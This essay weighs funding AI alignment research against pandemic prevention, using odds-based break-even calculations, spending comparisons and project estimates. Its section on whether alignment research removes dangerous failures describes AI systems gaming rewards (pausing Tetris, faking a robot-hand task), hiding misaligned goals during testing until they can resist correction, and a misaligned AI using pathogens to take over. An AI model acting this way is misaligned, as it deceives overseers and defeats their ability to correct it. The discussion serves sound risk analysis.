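Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this curve familiar in the debate about AI risk. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), he presents it through a dialogue. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. She worries that the company's head, Mr. Topaz, isn't taking security seriously, and asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips.

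Coral thinks the company is beyond help. Amber pleads that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, a few tactful tips might make success five times as likely and improve the odds to 200,000 to 1, but the percentage would still go "from 0.0% to 0.0%". She says that if the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

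Coral's arithmetic is correct. Multiplying the odds of success by five raises a 15% chance to 47%, a gain of 32 percentage points. The same multiplication raises her one-in-a-million chance by 0.0004 percentage points. Amber should spend her time on something else if she has an alternative.

Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving AI, and a funder can either multiply those odds by five through alignment work or eliminate every existential pandemic risk. The alignment work makes humanity about five times as likely to survive overall, while eliminating a pandemic risk of 1 in 30 makes survival only 3.4% more likely. Both options barely change the absolute chance of survival, but the alignment work is far better. Its advantage is larger than it would be if the chance of surviving AI were 15%, because multiplying the odds by five would then make survival only about three times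 as likely.

Coral recommends triage, which works when the alternatives are independent. A doctor leaves a dying patient for one who can live whether or not the first one dies. Amber could do the same, for example by backing a different drone company. The funder's two grants are more like treatments for two diseases in the same patient. If one disease will almost certainly kill him, curing the other doesn't help much.

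Yudkowsky later used the same curve to argue for carrying on. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to one of his later posts, he thinks humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the logarithm of its odds of survival. On that scale, multiplying the odds by five counts equally whatever the starting odds. The reply accepts these claims for the sake of argument but objects to his calling this "dying with dignity", which its writer finds demotivating.

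Log odds are a good way to measure progress when the chance of survival is tiny, but a funder shouldn't treat them as the goal. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance, which averages 0.55%. The second plan is better, but its average log odds are lower because averaging log odds gives the bad result too much weight.

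### When pandemic work wins again

An upper break-even exists only if, as p rises, the alignment gain falls faster than humanity's chance of surviving AI. When p goes from 90% to 99%, that chance becomes ten times smaller, and so does the value of the pandemic grant. If the alignment gain becomes twenty times smaller over the same range, AI safety's relative lead halves, and if this pattern continues, the lead eventually disappears.

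This could happen if the same problems that make p high also make research less useful. Suppose AI companies apply only some of the research that funders pay for, and the share they apply is equal to 1 − p. A high p might mean that reckless companies are racing each other, and such companies would probably ignore any result that slowed them down. The alignment gain then has an extra factor of (1 − p), which makes it proportional to p × (1 − p)². After the funder divides both gains by (1 − p), the two grants are equal when

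p × (1 − p) = K × q

The left side is small at both ends of the range and highest in the middle, so this equation usually has two solutions. These are the break-evens for a q of 1 in 30:

| Steepness ratio (K) | Pandemic work is better below | Pandemic work is better again above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 78.9% |

As K rises, the two break-even probabilities move towards each other, and they meet at 50% when K is 7.5. If K is higher than 7.5, pandemic work is better at every p. If K is 3, someone whose p is 95% should find the pandemic grant about twice as valuable as the alignment grant.

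The extra factor also weakens the alignment grant in the middle of the range. At a p of 50%, companies ignore half the research, so if K is 3, the pandemic grant lowers its odds six times as effectively as the alignment grant does. A funder who already allowed for wasted research when estimating K would count that waste twice by using this formula.

Nobody has shown that the share of useful research falls in exactly this way, but something like it is the best version of Coral's case. She thinks the company will fail partly because its leader doesn't listen. She compares an adviser with little authority to someone building a house who may touch the bricks only with tweezers. Good research may still improve the odds if p is high because alignment is technically difficult, but paying for more of it could be nearly worthless if p is high because the people in charge won't use it.

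### What the difficulty of alignment implies

The choice of curve follows from the funder's beliefs about how hard alignment is. Suppose AI will wipe out humanity unless people do enough work in time to prevent it, and nobody knows how much is enough. Then p is the chance that the required amount is larger than the amount people will do.

A small AI safety grant changes the outcome only if efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe would otherwise narrowly fail. Pandemic work has value in every case where humanity survives AI, however easily. AI safety's lead over pandemic work therefore depends on in how many of those cases humanity survives only narrowly.

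Possible futures are like candidates taking an exam, where passing means surviving AI. The alignment grant lowers the pass mark slightly, so it helps only candidates who would have narrowly failed. The pandemic grant makes passing a little more valuable for everyone who passes.

Suppose the marks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 marks. If half the candidates pass, they beat the pass mark by 8 marks on average. If the examiner raises the pass mark until only 1% pass, they beat it by 3.4 marks on average. The number who narrowly fail is now larger relative to the number who pass, so lowering the pass mark slightly increases passes by a larger percentage than when half passed.

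Now suppose a few candidates stole the exam paper beforehand and got full marks. They hardly affect the figures when half the class passes. But if the examiner raises the pass mark far enough, almost everyone who passes will have cheated, and moving it by a mark or two will make almost no difference.

The cheats correspond to a heavy lower tail in the distribution of difficulty, meaning a substantial chance that alignment needs far less work than people will do anyway. The table compares three distributions, each of which shifts towards greater difficulty as the funder becomes more pessimistic. For each one, it shows AI safety's relative lead as a multiple of the lead at p = 50%.

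| p | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy (heavy tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

With a normal distribution, the ratio of the alignment gain to the pandemic gain grows without limit as p approaches 100%. With a logistic distribution, which produces the S-shaped curve from before, the ratio levels off. With a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much thicker tails, the ratio is about the same at p = 99% as at p = 10%, so if pandemic work wins at 10%, it probably wins at 99% too. Close to 100%, the Cauchy distribution makes the alignment gain proportional to (1 − p)², as in the example of the reckless companies.

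If the logarithm of the chance of survival rises more and more slowly as people do more work, greater difficulty can never reduce AI safety's relative lead, so there is no upper break-even probability. This condition is fairly general. Normal and logistic distributions satisfy it, but a distribution with a heavy lower tail doesn't.

The units of work also matter when estimating the value of a grant. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work plausibly matters and AI would otherwise be misaligned. It then divides this chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that an additional researcher should contribute less than the average one, because 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. He preferred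 to spread the probability that research makes the difference over several doublings of total effort.

For example, suppose each doubling removes five percentage points of risk. Going from 500 to 1,000 researchers then removes 0.01 points per additional person, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 removes 0.005 points per person. The commenter assumed this pattern would hold only "over some range". Someone with a very high p may think the range starts well above today's effort, and therefore that small grants do almost nothing for now. If she also thinks there is some chance that alignment needs no special effort, she has the heavy lower tail that makes an upper break-even possible.

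### Safe, contested and hopeless worlds

The funder can use this result without drawing a probability distribution by sorting possible futures into three groups. In safe worlds, AI goes well whether or not anyone does more safety work. In hopeless worlds, it goes badly either way. In contested worlds, more safety work can change the outcome.

Suppose humanity survives AI in half of the contested worlds. If 60% of worlds are safe, 30% are contested and 10% are hopeless, p is 10% plus half of 30%, or 25%. A pessimist might think 6% are safe, 3% are contested and 91% are hopeless, which makes p 92.5%.

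Suppose also that the alignment grant removes 1 part in 100,000 of the AI risk in contested worlds and has no effect in other worlds. As in the running example, the pandemic grant removes 3 parts in 100,000 of a pandemic risk of 1 in 30. Gains are again expressed as chances in 10 million.

| Safe / contested / hopeless | p | Alignment gain | Pandemic gain | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 25% | 14.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
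| 6% / 3% / 91% | 92.5% | 1.45 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 7% / 1% / 92% | 92.5% | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The optimist in the first row and the pessimist in the second have very different estimates of p, but both should choose alignment, which comes out ahead by the same ratio in each row. Neither grant achieves anything in hopeless worlds, so making those worlds more likely reduces both gains by the same proportion.

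The last row has the same p as the second, but its relative lead is only a third as large, so pandemic work ranks higher. Someone could easily hold this view if, for example, she thinks that advanced AI will almost certainly destroy humanity's future if anyone builds it, and that there is a 7% chance nobody builds it this century. Nearly all her hope then lies in worlds where alignment research is unnecessary but a pandemic could still do terrible damage.

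The last two rows differ in how much of the chance of survival comes from contested worlds. In the second row, contested worlds supply 1.5 of the 7.5 percentage points of survival, or 20%. In the third, they supply half a point, or about 7%. With these grants, alignment is better if contested worlds supply more than about 10% of humanity's chance of surviving AI. This threshold is 3/29, which equals R times the odds of q because the contested worlds are evenly balanced between survival and catastrophe.

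The same sorting explains the lower break-even. If 98% of worlds are safe, 1% are contested and 1% are hopeless, p is only 1.5%, and contested worlds account for about half a percent of humanity's chance of survival. Pandemic work is then better by a wide margin. Safe worlds also far outnumber contested ones in the last row of the table. There, p is high because many worlds are hopeless, but those worlds don't affect the choice.

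### Walking the tightrope

Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a similar distinction in a talk at Effective Altruism Global: London on 20 May 2023. In a "bumper" scenario, people avoid catastrophe whatever they do, just as bumpers on a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter. In a "waterfall" scenario, they are doomed whatever they do. In a "tightrope" scenario, the danger is real, but people can avoid catastrophe if they act carefully. These match the safe, hopeless and contested worlds, respectively.

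Garfinkel connects the scenarios to how much protection AI will need. People are in a bumper scenario if weak protections are enough, and in a waterfall scenario if only extreme ones would work. He recommends paying special attention to the cases in between, where the necessary protections are substantial but plausible.

In *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, a written version of the talk, Alexander Saeri writes that people should mostly act as if they are in a tightrope scenario, however probable it is, because that is the only scenario in which their actions matter. Garfinkel looked over this version quickly. In the slides, the advice is more cautious. It is for people who already work on reducing catastrophic AI risks, and it applies even if the probability of a tightrope scenario "is not very high".

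The funder is choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention, so she needs to know how likely a tightrope scenario is compared with a bumper scenario. Pandemic prevention still helps in a bumper scenario, because it protects a future that AI was never going to destroy. She can ignore waterfall scenarios, where both grants are useless. Someone who has already decided to work on AI safety can ignore both bumper and waterfall scenarios when choosing between AI projects, since none of the projects makes a difference in either.

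If she gives the tightrope a 1% chance, the better grant depends on how she splits the other 99% between the bumper and the waterfall. With 1% on the bumper and 98% on the waterfall, alignment is better, because the tightrope accounts for a third of the remaining chance of a good outcome. With 7% on the bumper, as in the last row of the table, pandemic prevention is better.

### Karnofsky's reply

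Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about where humanity is on the curve. He argues that we aren't stuck at the bottom and that every bit of improvement helps. He thinks humanity has more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and nobody has a surprising new insight. He also thinks all three kinds of world are possible: safety work might decide the outcome, but humanity might also be doomed even if that work goes as well as anyone could reasonably expect, or be fine even if it goes very badly.

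Some of Karnofsky's reasons for hope point to contested worlds. AI companies could train "watchdog" systems to argue that other systems are dangerous, or test their models intensively for bad behaviour. These measures might work without any breakthrough, but someone has to develop them and persuade companies to use them. Other reasons point to safe worlds. Karnofsky thinks alignment could plausibly turn out to be easy, trivial or not a problem at all for AI at roughly human level, in which case more research does little good.

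Both kinds of reason lower p, but they have opposite effects on the choice between the grants. The pessimist starts with 6% safe, 3% contested and 91% hopeless worlds. Suppose Karnofsky persuades her that 20 percentage points of the hopeless worlds belong elsewhere. Moving them all to the contested group lowers her p to 82.5% and makes the alignment grant more than six times as valuable as the pandemic grant. Moving them all to the safe group lowers her p to 72.5% and makes the alignment grant only about half as valuable as the pandemic grant. Becoming more optimistic about AI can therefore be a reason to give to pandemic prevention, even when p is still above 70%.

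Karnofsky concludes that there are many useful things to do besides wait for a miracle, and he gives AI companies' messy but helpful precautions as an example of what might be enough. He compares them to a bednet full of holes, which may still save someone from malaria. I find the comparison persuasive as an argument that contested worlds exist, because most successful efforts against large dangers have been imperfect. It is less useful for estimating how common those worlds are compared with safe ones, which is the number the funder needs.

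She can estimate it by imagining that the century has ended without AI destroying humanity's future, and then explaining why. If her most likely explanations are that nobody built such powerful systems, or that they turned out to be harmless by default, most of her hope comes from safe worlds. If she thinks first of a test that caught a dangerous system just in time, or of a training method that researchers finished a year before companies needed it, much of her hope comes from contested worlds. With the grants in the running example, alignment is the better choice if explanations of the second kind make up more than about a tenth of the total.

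Her answer may also depend on which AI grant she is considering. Garfinkel lists several kinds of protection, including better knowledge of how to make AI safe, better defences against dangerous systems, and constraints such as licensing or emergency government orders, and he notes that they can partly substitute for each other. Someone who thinks researchers can't solve alignment in time might still think governments could delay the most dangerous systems. She would then believe that policy work could change the outcome in many worlds where alignment research could not. Before she chooses pandemics over AI, she should repeat the comparison using a policy grant instead of a research grant.

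## Setting the tractability ratio

Most of the examples so far have used R = 3, but only because the funder assumed it. The lower break-even rises with R, so she needs some evidence of how large R is. She can draw on three kinds of evidence, all weak: how much money each field already has, published assumptions about what large programmes achieve, and the projects themselves.

### How much each field already spends

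The argument from neglectedness is that the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. If each doubling of spending removes 10% of the remaining risk, a dollar removes ten times as large a fraction in a field that spends $100 million a year as in one that spends $1 billion. For small grants, this amounts to what economists call logarithmic returns:

fraction of risk removed = h × size of grant / current spending

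Here h measures how readily the problem yields to effort. If 1% more spending removes 0.15% of the risk, h is 0.15, which corresponds to about 10% per doubling. Dividing the formula for pandemics by the one for AI gives

R = (AI safety spending / pandemic spending) × (h for pandemics / h for AI)

If effort reduces the odds of each catastrophe in this way, instead of its probability, the same expression gives K.

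If h is the same for both problems, the two grants are equally good when the ratio of spending matches the ratio of the odds of catastrophe. Spending three times as much on AI safety as on pandemics is then the right balance if the odds of an AI catastrophe are three times as high, so a large spending ratio doesn't by itself show that AI safety has too much money.

The funder now needs the two totals. Eleven philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses from public information, and some grants may be counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. It excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety.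 Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people who do this work might fit on one transatlantic flight, but their salaries and computing costs could still be large.

Pandemic spending is harder to count. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, and cites an estimate of about $130 billion for worldwide spending on outbreaks. Very little of this is for the worst pandemics. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, says the same of government health-security budgets. At the low end, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to spend just over $100 million on biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It also expected to spend about $1 billion on AI safety that year.

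Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to find a middle figure. He discounted the billions that governments spend according to how much that spending helps against global catastrophic biological risks, and arrived at about $1 billion a year. He called this figure a guesstimate, and it is older than the others.

Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. About 160 people work full-time on preventing existential pandemics, while AI safety organisations and teams had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Both counts are rough. The pandemic count leaves out people who work on biosecurity as only part of their job, and the AI count leaves out many university researchers.

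If h is the same for both problems, each way of counting gives a value of R:

| What the funder counts | AI safety | Pandemic work | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's expected grants, 2026 | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| Full-time staff | 1,100 | 160 | 7 |
| AI philanthropy and Lewis's adjusted figure | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | 1.8 |
| AI philanthropy and US biodefence | $1.8 billion | $27 billion | 0.07 |
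| AI philanthropy and worldwide outbreak spending | $1.8 billion | $130 billion | 0.01 |

The highest value is about 700 times the lowest, which shows the usual problem with arguments from neglectedness. Someone can make either cause look neglected by choosing what to count.

The last two rows are the least believable because they count a dollar for seasonal flu surveillance the same as a dollar for stopping an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone. The first row goes too far the other way. It assumes that general health spending contributes nothing, but a hospital that can isolate patients helps somewhat in any pandemic.

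Suppose all dedicated work on catastrophic pandemics costs $200 million a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving spends, and general outbreak spending is 0.3% as useful per dollar. The $130 billion of general spending then counts as about $400 million, which brings the pandemic total to $600 million. R is $1.8 billion divided by $600 million, or 3. It rises to 9 if general spending is useless against the worst pandemics, and falls to 1.2 if general spending is 1% as useful as dedicated spending. Nobody has measured this percentage, and it affects R more than any of the published budgets do.

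R also depends on which year's spending the funder uses. AI safety philanthropy was on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, and the same calculation with the 2025 figure gives an R of 0.9 instead of 3. But alignment research stays useful after the year in which it is funded, so the relevant quantity is probably the total useful work people will have done by the time the danger arrives, including work that other funders haven't paid for yet. If the funder expects AI safety budgets to keep growing quickly, she should use a higher R than she would calculate from past spending.

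Logarithmic returns also fail in very small fields. The formula implies that the first dollar is almost infinitely valuable, but a field with no competent teams can't do much with even a million dollars. Coefficient Giving includes recruiting and training people among its four biosecurity priorities, which suggests that the field is short of people as well as money. That shortage supports Ajeya Cotra's advice that some generalists should move to biosecurity, but her advice is about where people should work, and R may be lower for a funder who can offer only money.

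The remaining term to set is h. A pathogen has to get into a human body, and doctors and engineers know a lot about preventing that. A misaligned AI might act through computers, markets, infrastructure or persuasion, so it is harder to say what a defence would look like. This suggests a higher h for pandemics. But a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a good safety method could spread to all of them quickly, whereas thousands of laboratories handle pathogens. Lewis thought that progress on biological risks was "moderately tractable" but didn't expect any single solution. These considerations justify at most a small adjustment either way. If doubling pandemic work removes twice as large a fraction of pandemic risk as doubling AI safety work removes of AI risk, the R of 3 in the worked example becomes 6.

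### What published cost assumptions imply

The ratio would be simpler to set if someone had already worked out how much a given sum of money reduces each risk. Two papers come close, but neither was written to compare AI with pandemics.

The pandemic figure could come from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose $250 billion health programme removes 1% of existential biological risk. They base the cost on a World Bank estimate of $1.9–3.4 billion a year for the first five years, and assume lower maintenance costs and occasional upgrades for the rest of the century. If the reduction is spread evenly over the spending, each million dollars removes 4 parts in 100 million of the risk.

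The AI figure could come from *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use Ord's estimates to calculate a 1.85% chance of one from these three sources in the next decade. They project that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points, though they think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

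As fractions of the 1.85% risk, these reductions are 5.4% for the cautious estimate and 27% for the better one. At the full $400 billion, the cautious estimate comes to about 14 parts in 100 million per million dollars. It would be hasty to divide 4 by 14 at this point and conclude from the resulting R of 0.3 that the lower break-even is about 1%.

The main mistake is treating the 14 as a figure for AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The 0.3 therefore compares one pandemic programme with another, and is almost no help in judging alignment research.

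She can't repair the calculation by using only the $10 billion either, because Shulman and Thornley don't divide the benefit among the three risks. Ord's figures, spread evenly over ten decades, give a decade's risk of about 1.05% from AI, 0.5% from nuclear war and 0.3% from engineered pandemics. Here are two ways of dividing the cautious 0.1-point reduction:

| Fraction of AI risk removed | Fraction of pandemic risk removed | Fraction of nuclear risk removed | R |
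|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1.6% | 10 |

Both rows add up to the published total of 0.1 points, but they give different values of R. In the first, AI safety removes the same fraction as pandemic work at a thirtieth of the cost, so R is 1/30. In the second, pandemic work removes 300 times as large a fraction as AI safety at 30 times the cost, so R is 10.

The 0.5-point estimate is slightly more informative, but it favours a low R only if the total pandemic risk is as low as 0.3%. In that case, at least 0.2 points would have to come from the AI and nuclear measures, which together cost $20 billion. Shulman and Thornley point out that Ord's pandemic figure covers only existential catastrophes, and that the chance of a pandemic killing 5 billion people must be higher.

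Another problem is that both papers deliberately use cautious figures, which suit their own arguments. Millett and Snyder-Beattie want to show that reducing existential risks can be more cost-effective than reducing ordinary ones, so a low figure for the existential benefit makes their conclusion more convincing. Shulman and Thornley want to show that the measures pass an ordinary government cost-benefit test. They don't need a precise estimate, because even the 0.1-point reduction is worth at least $646 billion to Americans, well above the cost.

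Dividing one cautious estimate by another does not make the ratio cautious. Suppose a pandemic programme removes between 1% and 10% of pandemic risk, and an equally expensive AI programme removes between 5% and 25% of AI risk. Dividing the two low figures gives an R of 0.2. The true value could be anything from 0.04 to 2, and 0.2 is neither a lower limit nor a best guess.

Both papers also give averages for large programmes, but the funder wants to know what one more million would achieve. Much of the pandemic spending on Shulman and Thornley's list would be worthwhile anyway, and they argue that the measures would be justified even if they only made outbreaks like COVID-19 rarer. Dividing the list's whole cost by the reduction in the worst risks makes pandemic work look expensive, but a funder who cares only about those risks would buy a small part of the list. Millett and Snyder-Beattie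 likewise think there are probably far cheaper ways to reduce extinction risk than improving every health system in the world.

A different problem with the AI budget is that philanthropists may already have paid for much of what Shulman and Thornley had in mind. The budget averages up to $1 billion a year, and they expected to spend more than that in 2026. If they did, the funder's million would come on top of that spending.

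### Protective equipment, detection and clean air

The remaining option is to look at what a million dollars would buy. For pandemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% may be far too low if the money buys a stockpile of respirators, because the 1% assumes a weapon designed to defeat medical countermeasures. Vaccines and drugs have to match the pathogen, but a good respirator filters particles out of the air, and it is hard to design a virus that gets around that.

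Coefficient Giving seems to take a similar view. In its 2026 call for proposals, which closed in May, it prioritises protective equipment and cleaning air with filters or disinfectant vapours, with the aim of reducing the number of pathogens people inhale by orders of magnitude. It has already supported ProEquip, which is working on respirator stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops several ways of stopping transmission.

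A stockpile of protective equipment could let power, water and food workers go to work safely, which may help society survive a very deadly pandemic long enough to find a treatment. But the equipment has to be stockpiled beforehand, fit the workers and reach them in time. It also wouldn't be enough against every threat. 80,000 Hours describes the danger of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could persist in soil and dust, so protecting workers on their shifts would not save people who breathed contaminated air at home. Scientists can't make mirror bacteria yet but might be able to in less than a decade.

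People would need clean rooms for that. In rough early tests, researchers using only tape and towels reduced the particles that are hardest to filter by a factor of about 30. They would like untrained households to achieve a factor of 1,000 for at least a week. Much of the basic evidence is still missing. For example, Coefficient Giving suggests projects to find out whether household textiles can replace proper air filters, and to develop simple ways to measure how many microbes a treatment removes from a room.

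Ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 222 nanometres is another way to disinfect air while people are in the room. Coefficient Giving lists it outside its core priorities, along with metagenomic sequencing, which detects pathogens by reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for known ones. It might still fund an outstanding proposal for either. The list is weak evidence about tractability, because a technology could be a low priority either because it is unpromising or only because others are funding it.

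Philanthropic work on detection is at an early stage. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on catastrophic biological risks, announces Blueprint Biosecurity's first call for proposals on detecting threats without knowing in advance what they are. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a network to monitor wastewater and waterways across the United States would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The funder's million could pay for a pilot or for advocacy, but not for a noticeable part of the network. Early warning saves lives only if people can respond to it, so detection is worth more in a country that already has the respirators.

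To estimate g for a project like this, she has to multiply several guesses. Suppose a shortage of respirators would be decisive in 20% of existential pandemics. Suppose also that a complete stockpile has a 25% chance of preventing the catastrophe in those cases, after allowing for the chance that a government would have built it anyway. If the stockpile costs $2 billion, $1 million pays for 1/2,000 of it, and g is 0.2 × 0.25 / 2,000, or 2.5 parts in 100,000. These inputs are invented, but someone could investigate each one.

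### Does alignment research remove the dangerous failures?

One input to the same calculation is much harder to investigate for an alignment grant. Researchers can test whether a method removes a failure from today's AI systems, but the funder needs to know whether it would also work on a system capable of causing an existential catastrophe.

Failures in today's AI systems are often easy to recognise. Shulman and Thornley list several, including a system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and one that used a camera trick to convince people that a robot hand was completing its task. They write that such failures have had little consequence so far because people could switch the systems off or change the reward. This is evidence that people can correct misaligned systems, but it comes from cases in which someone noticed the failure and the system couldn't prevent the correction.

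A more capable system might understand that people would modify it if they discovered its goal. It would then have a reason to behave well in training and hide that goal until it could resist. Shulman and Thornley describe a simple version of this problem that has already occurred, in which digital organisms evolved to behave differently under observation and so escaped a penalty for reproducing.

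A good test result gives only limited evidence of how much a training method reduces p. Suppose a method removes 90% of the failures that researchers find, but 95% of p comes from systems that would hide their failures during testing. If the method has no effect on hidden failures, it removes at most 4.5% of p. It could also do harm by removing the visible failures that would have warned people. Or it might reduce hidden failures too, by changing the system's goals as well as its visible behavior, and the 90% result can't distinguish between these possibilities.

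Better experiments can reduce this uncertainty. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether another team can find it without being told what it is. They can also develop a method on one model and test it on a more capable one. If it works as well on the second model, that is some reason to expect it to keep working. But the hidden goal is limited to what researchers could think of, and even the more capable model can't yet take over anything. Nobody can test in advance whether a method will still work once models are capable enough for a failure to be dangerous.

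Suppose hidden goals account for 10% of p, and a $1 billion research programme to find them has a 10% chance of producing a method that works on dangerous systems and that companies use. A million dollars pays for a thousandth of the programme, so f is 0.1 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 1 part in 100,000. Dividing the respirator stockpile's g of 2.5 parts in 100,000 by f gives an R of 2.5.

R rises to 12.5 if the chance that the method works and companies use it is 2% instead of 10%, and falls to 0.5 if the chance is 50%. Thoughtful people hold all three estimates. Those who expect dangerous systems to resemble today's will probably lean towards 50%, and those who expect them to be good at deception towards 2% or less.

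Examining projects this closely introduces its own bias. A stockpile of respirators that a funder can count is easier to picture than the hidden goals that a research paper removed, and she may mistake this for a higher chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The 20% and 25% in the pandemic example deserve as much doubt as the 10% in the AI example, since nobody has tested respirators in a pandemic that threatened to end civilisation either.

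### When safety work speeds up AI

A safety grant can also raise p. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably makes them more useful and easier to sell. The developer can spend the extra revenue on more powerful systems, which leaves less time to make those systems safe. Research into how models work internally might help developers train better models as well as safer ones.

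A false sense of security could have a similar effect. Shulman and Thornley worry that competing companies and countries will cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a system. A safety technique that seems to work may persuade another developer that it can safely go ahead.

The funder should subtract these harms from f. Suppose an alignment grant directly removes 1 part in 100,000 of the AI risk but also speeds up AI development, which adds back 40% of that, so the net f is 0.6 parts in 100,000. With a g of 3 parts in 100,000, R rises from 3 to 5, and with q at 1 in 30 the lower break-even rises from 9.4% to 14.7%. If faster development cancels the whole benefit, R has no finite value, and pandemic prevention is better at every p. If the harm exceeds the benefit, the grant makes things worse, and she shouldn't make it even if she has no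 alternative.

This applies much more to some grants than to others. Research that improves the training of commercial models is the most likely to speed up development. Work on rules for when developers must stop probably slows it, as do dangerous-capability tests that can delay a release. Grants for a technique that every AI company would gladly fund on its own are doubtful for two reasons, because they may add little safety research and may also improve the product.

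Pandemic grants can do harm too. 80,000 Hours warns that vaccine research can uncover mutations that make a disease more infectious, and that publishing such findings may help an attacker. The risk is considerable for laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and almost absent for stockpiling respirators. If the funder compares a careful pandemic grant with a careless alignment grant, she will get a high R that is a poor measure of how the two fields compare.

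### A range for R

A range of about 1 to 10 is defensible for R, with 3 as a reasonable middle value. These values come mainly from the spending figures, which give an R of about 9 if general outbreak spending is useless and about 1.2 if it is 1% as useful as dedicated work. The project examples also give a middle value near 3, but their inputs are invented, so they provide little independent confirmation. The published cost assumptions don't narrow the range.

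R could be below 1 if ordinary health-security budgets do more against engineered pathogens than their critics believe, or if today's alignment methods carry over well to more capable systems. It could be above 10 if those methods mostly fail, or if safety research greatly speeds up AI development. The range is meant for the best grants the funder can find in each field, not for random ones, which could easily be worthless.

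With Ord's q, an R of 1 to 10 puts the lower break-even between 3.3% and 25.6%. Someone whose p is below 3% should choose pandemic prevention at any R in this range, and someone whose p is 30% should choose alignment. For values of p in between, the choice depends on evidence that people could collect but mostly haven't.

The most useful missing number is probably the share of the $130 billion that would help against a pathogen designed to defeat medicine. An audit of a few large health-security budgets could at least show whether that share is closer to 0.1% or 1%. Trials in which untrained people fit respirators and seal rooms would show how much protection the equipment gives outside a laboratory. AI safety researchers could test each method on models more capable than the one they developed it on, using failures they hadn't seen, and publish how well it works.

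The funder could also ask a biosecurity grantmaking team and an AI safety one to show her the best proposals they turned down for lack of money, and to tell her what they would do with another million. If one team has several strong projects waiting and the other is struggling to find any, that would be better evidence about what her own grant could achieve than the total budgets are.

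## Adjusting for overlap, timing and unequal stakes

With R at 3 and q at 1 in 30, alignment becomes the better grant once p passes 9.4%. That figure depends on three simplifications that are hard to defend. The calculation assumes that each grant lowers only one risk, although pandemic defences might also stop an AI that attacks with a pathogen. It also leaves out AI's effect on pandemic risk and counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad. Correcting just one of these can lower the break-even to 2% or remove it altogether. The funder can see how much each one matters by correcting it alone and holding R and q fixed.

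### AI attacks that use pathogens

A misaligned AI might release a pathogen to kill people, or to weaken governments before it takes over. Such a catastrophe counts toward p, but respirators and clean air could still help prevent it, so the pandemic grant has a second benefit.

Suppose a tenth of p runs through pathogens, and the pandemic grant removes the same fraction g of that part as it does of q. Its gain is then

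g × q × (1 − p) + g × (p / 10) × (1 − q)

The alignment gain is still f × p × (1 − q). Setting the two equal and dividing by f × (1 − p) × (1 − q) gives

odds of p = R × odds of q + (R / 10) × odds of p

When R is 3, the last term is 0.3 times the odds of p, so the remaining 0.7 times the odds must equal 3/29. The odds are therefore about 0.148, and the break-even probability is 12.9%.

If R is 10, the last term alone is as large as the odds of p, and alignment can never catch up. The pandemic grant removes ten times as large a fraction of a tenth of the AI risk, so it lowers p by as much as the alignment grant does, and it prevents ordinary pandemics as well. More generally, pandemic work wins at every p if the share of p that runs through pathogens is at least 1/R. These are the results for an R of 3:

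| Share of p that pandemic defences could address | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4% |
| 5% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 20.5% |
| 30% | 50.8% |
| A third or more | None: pandemic work always wins |

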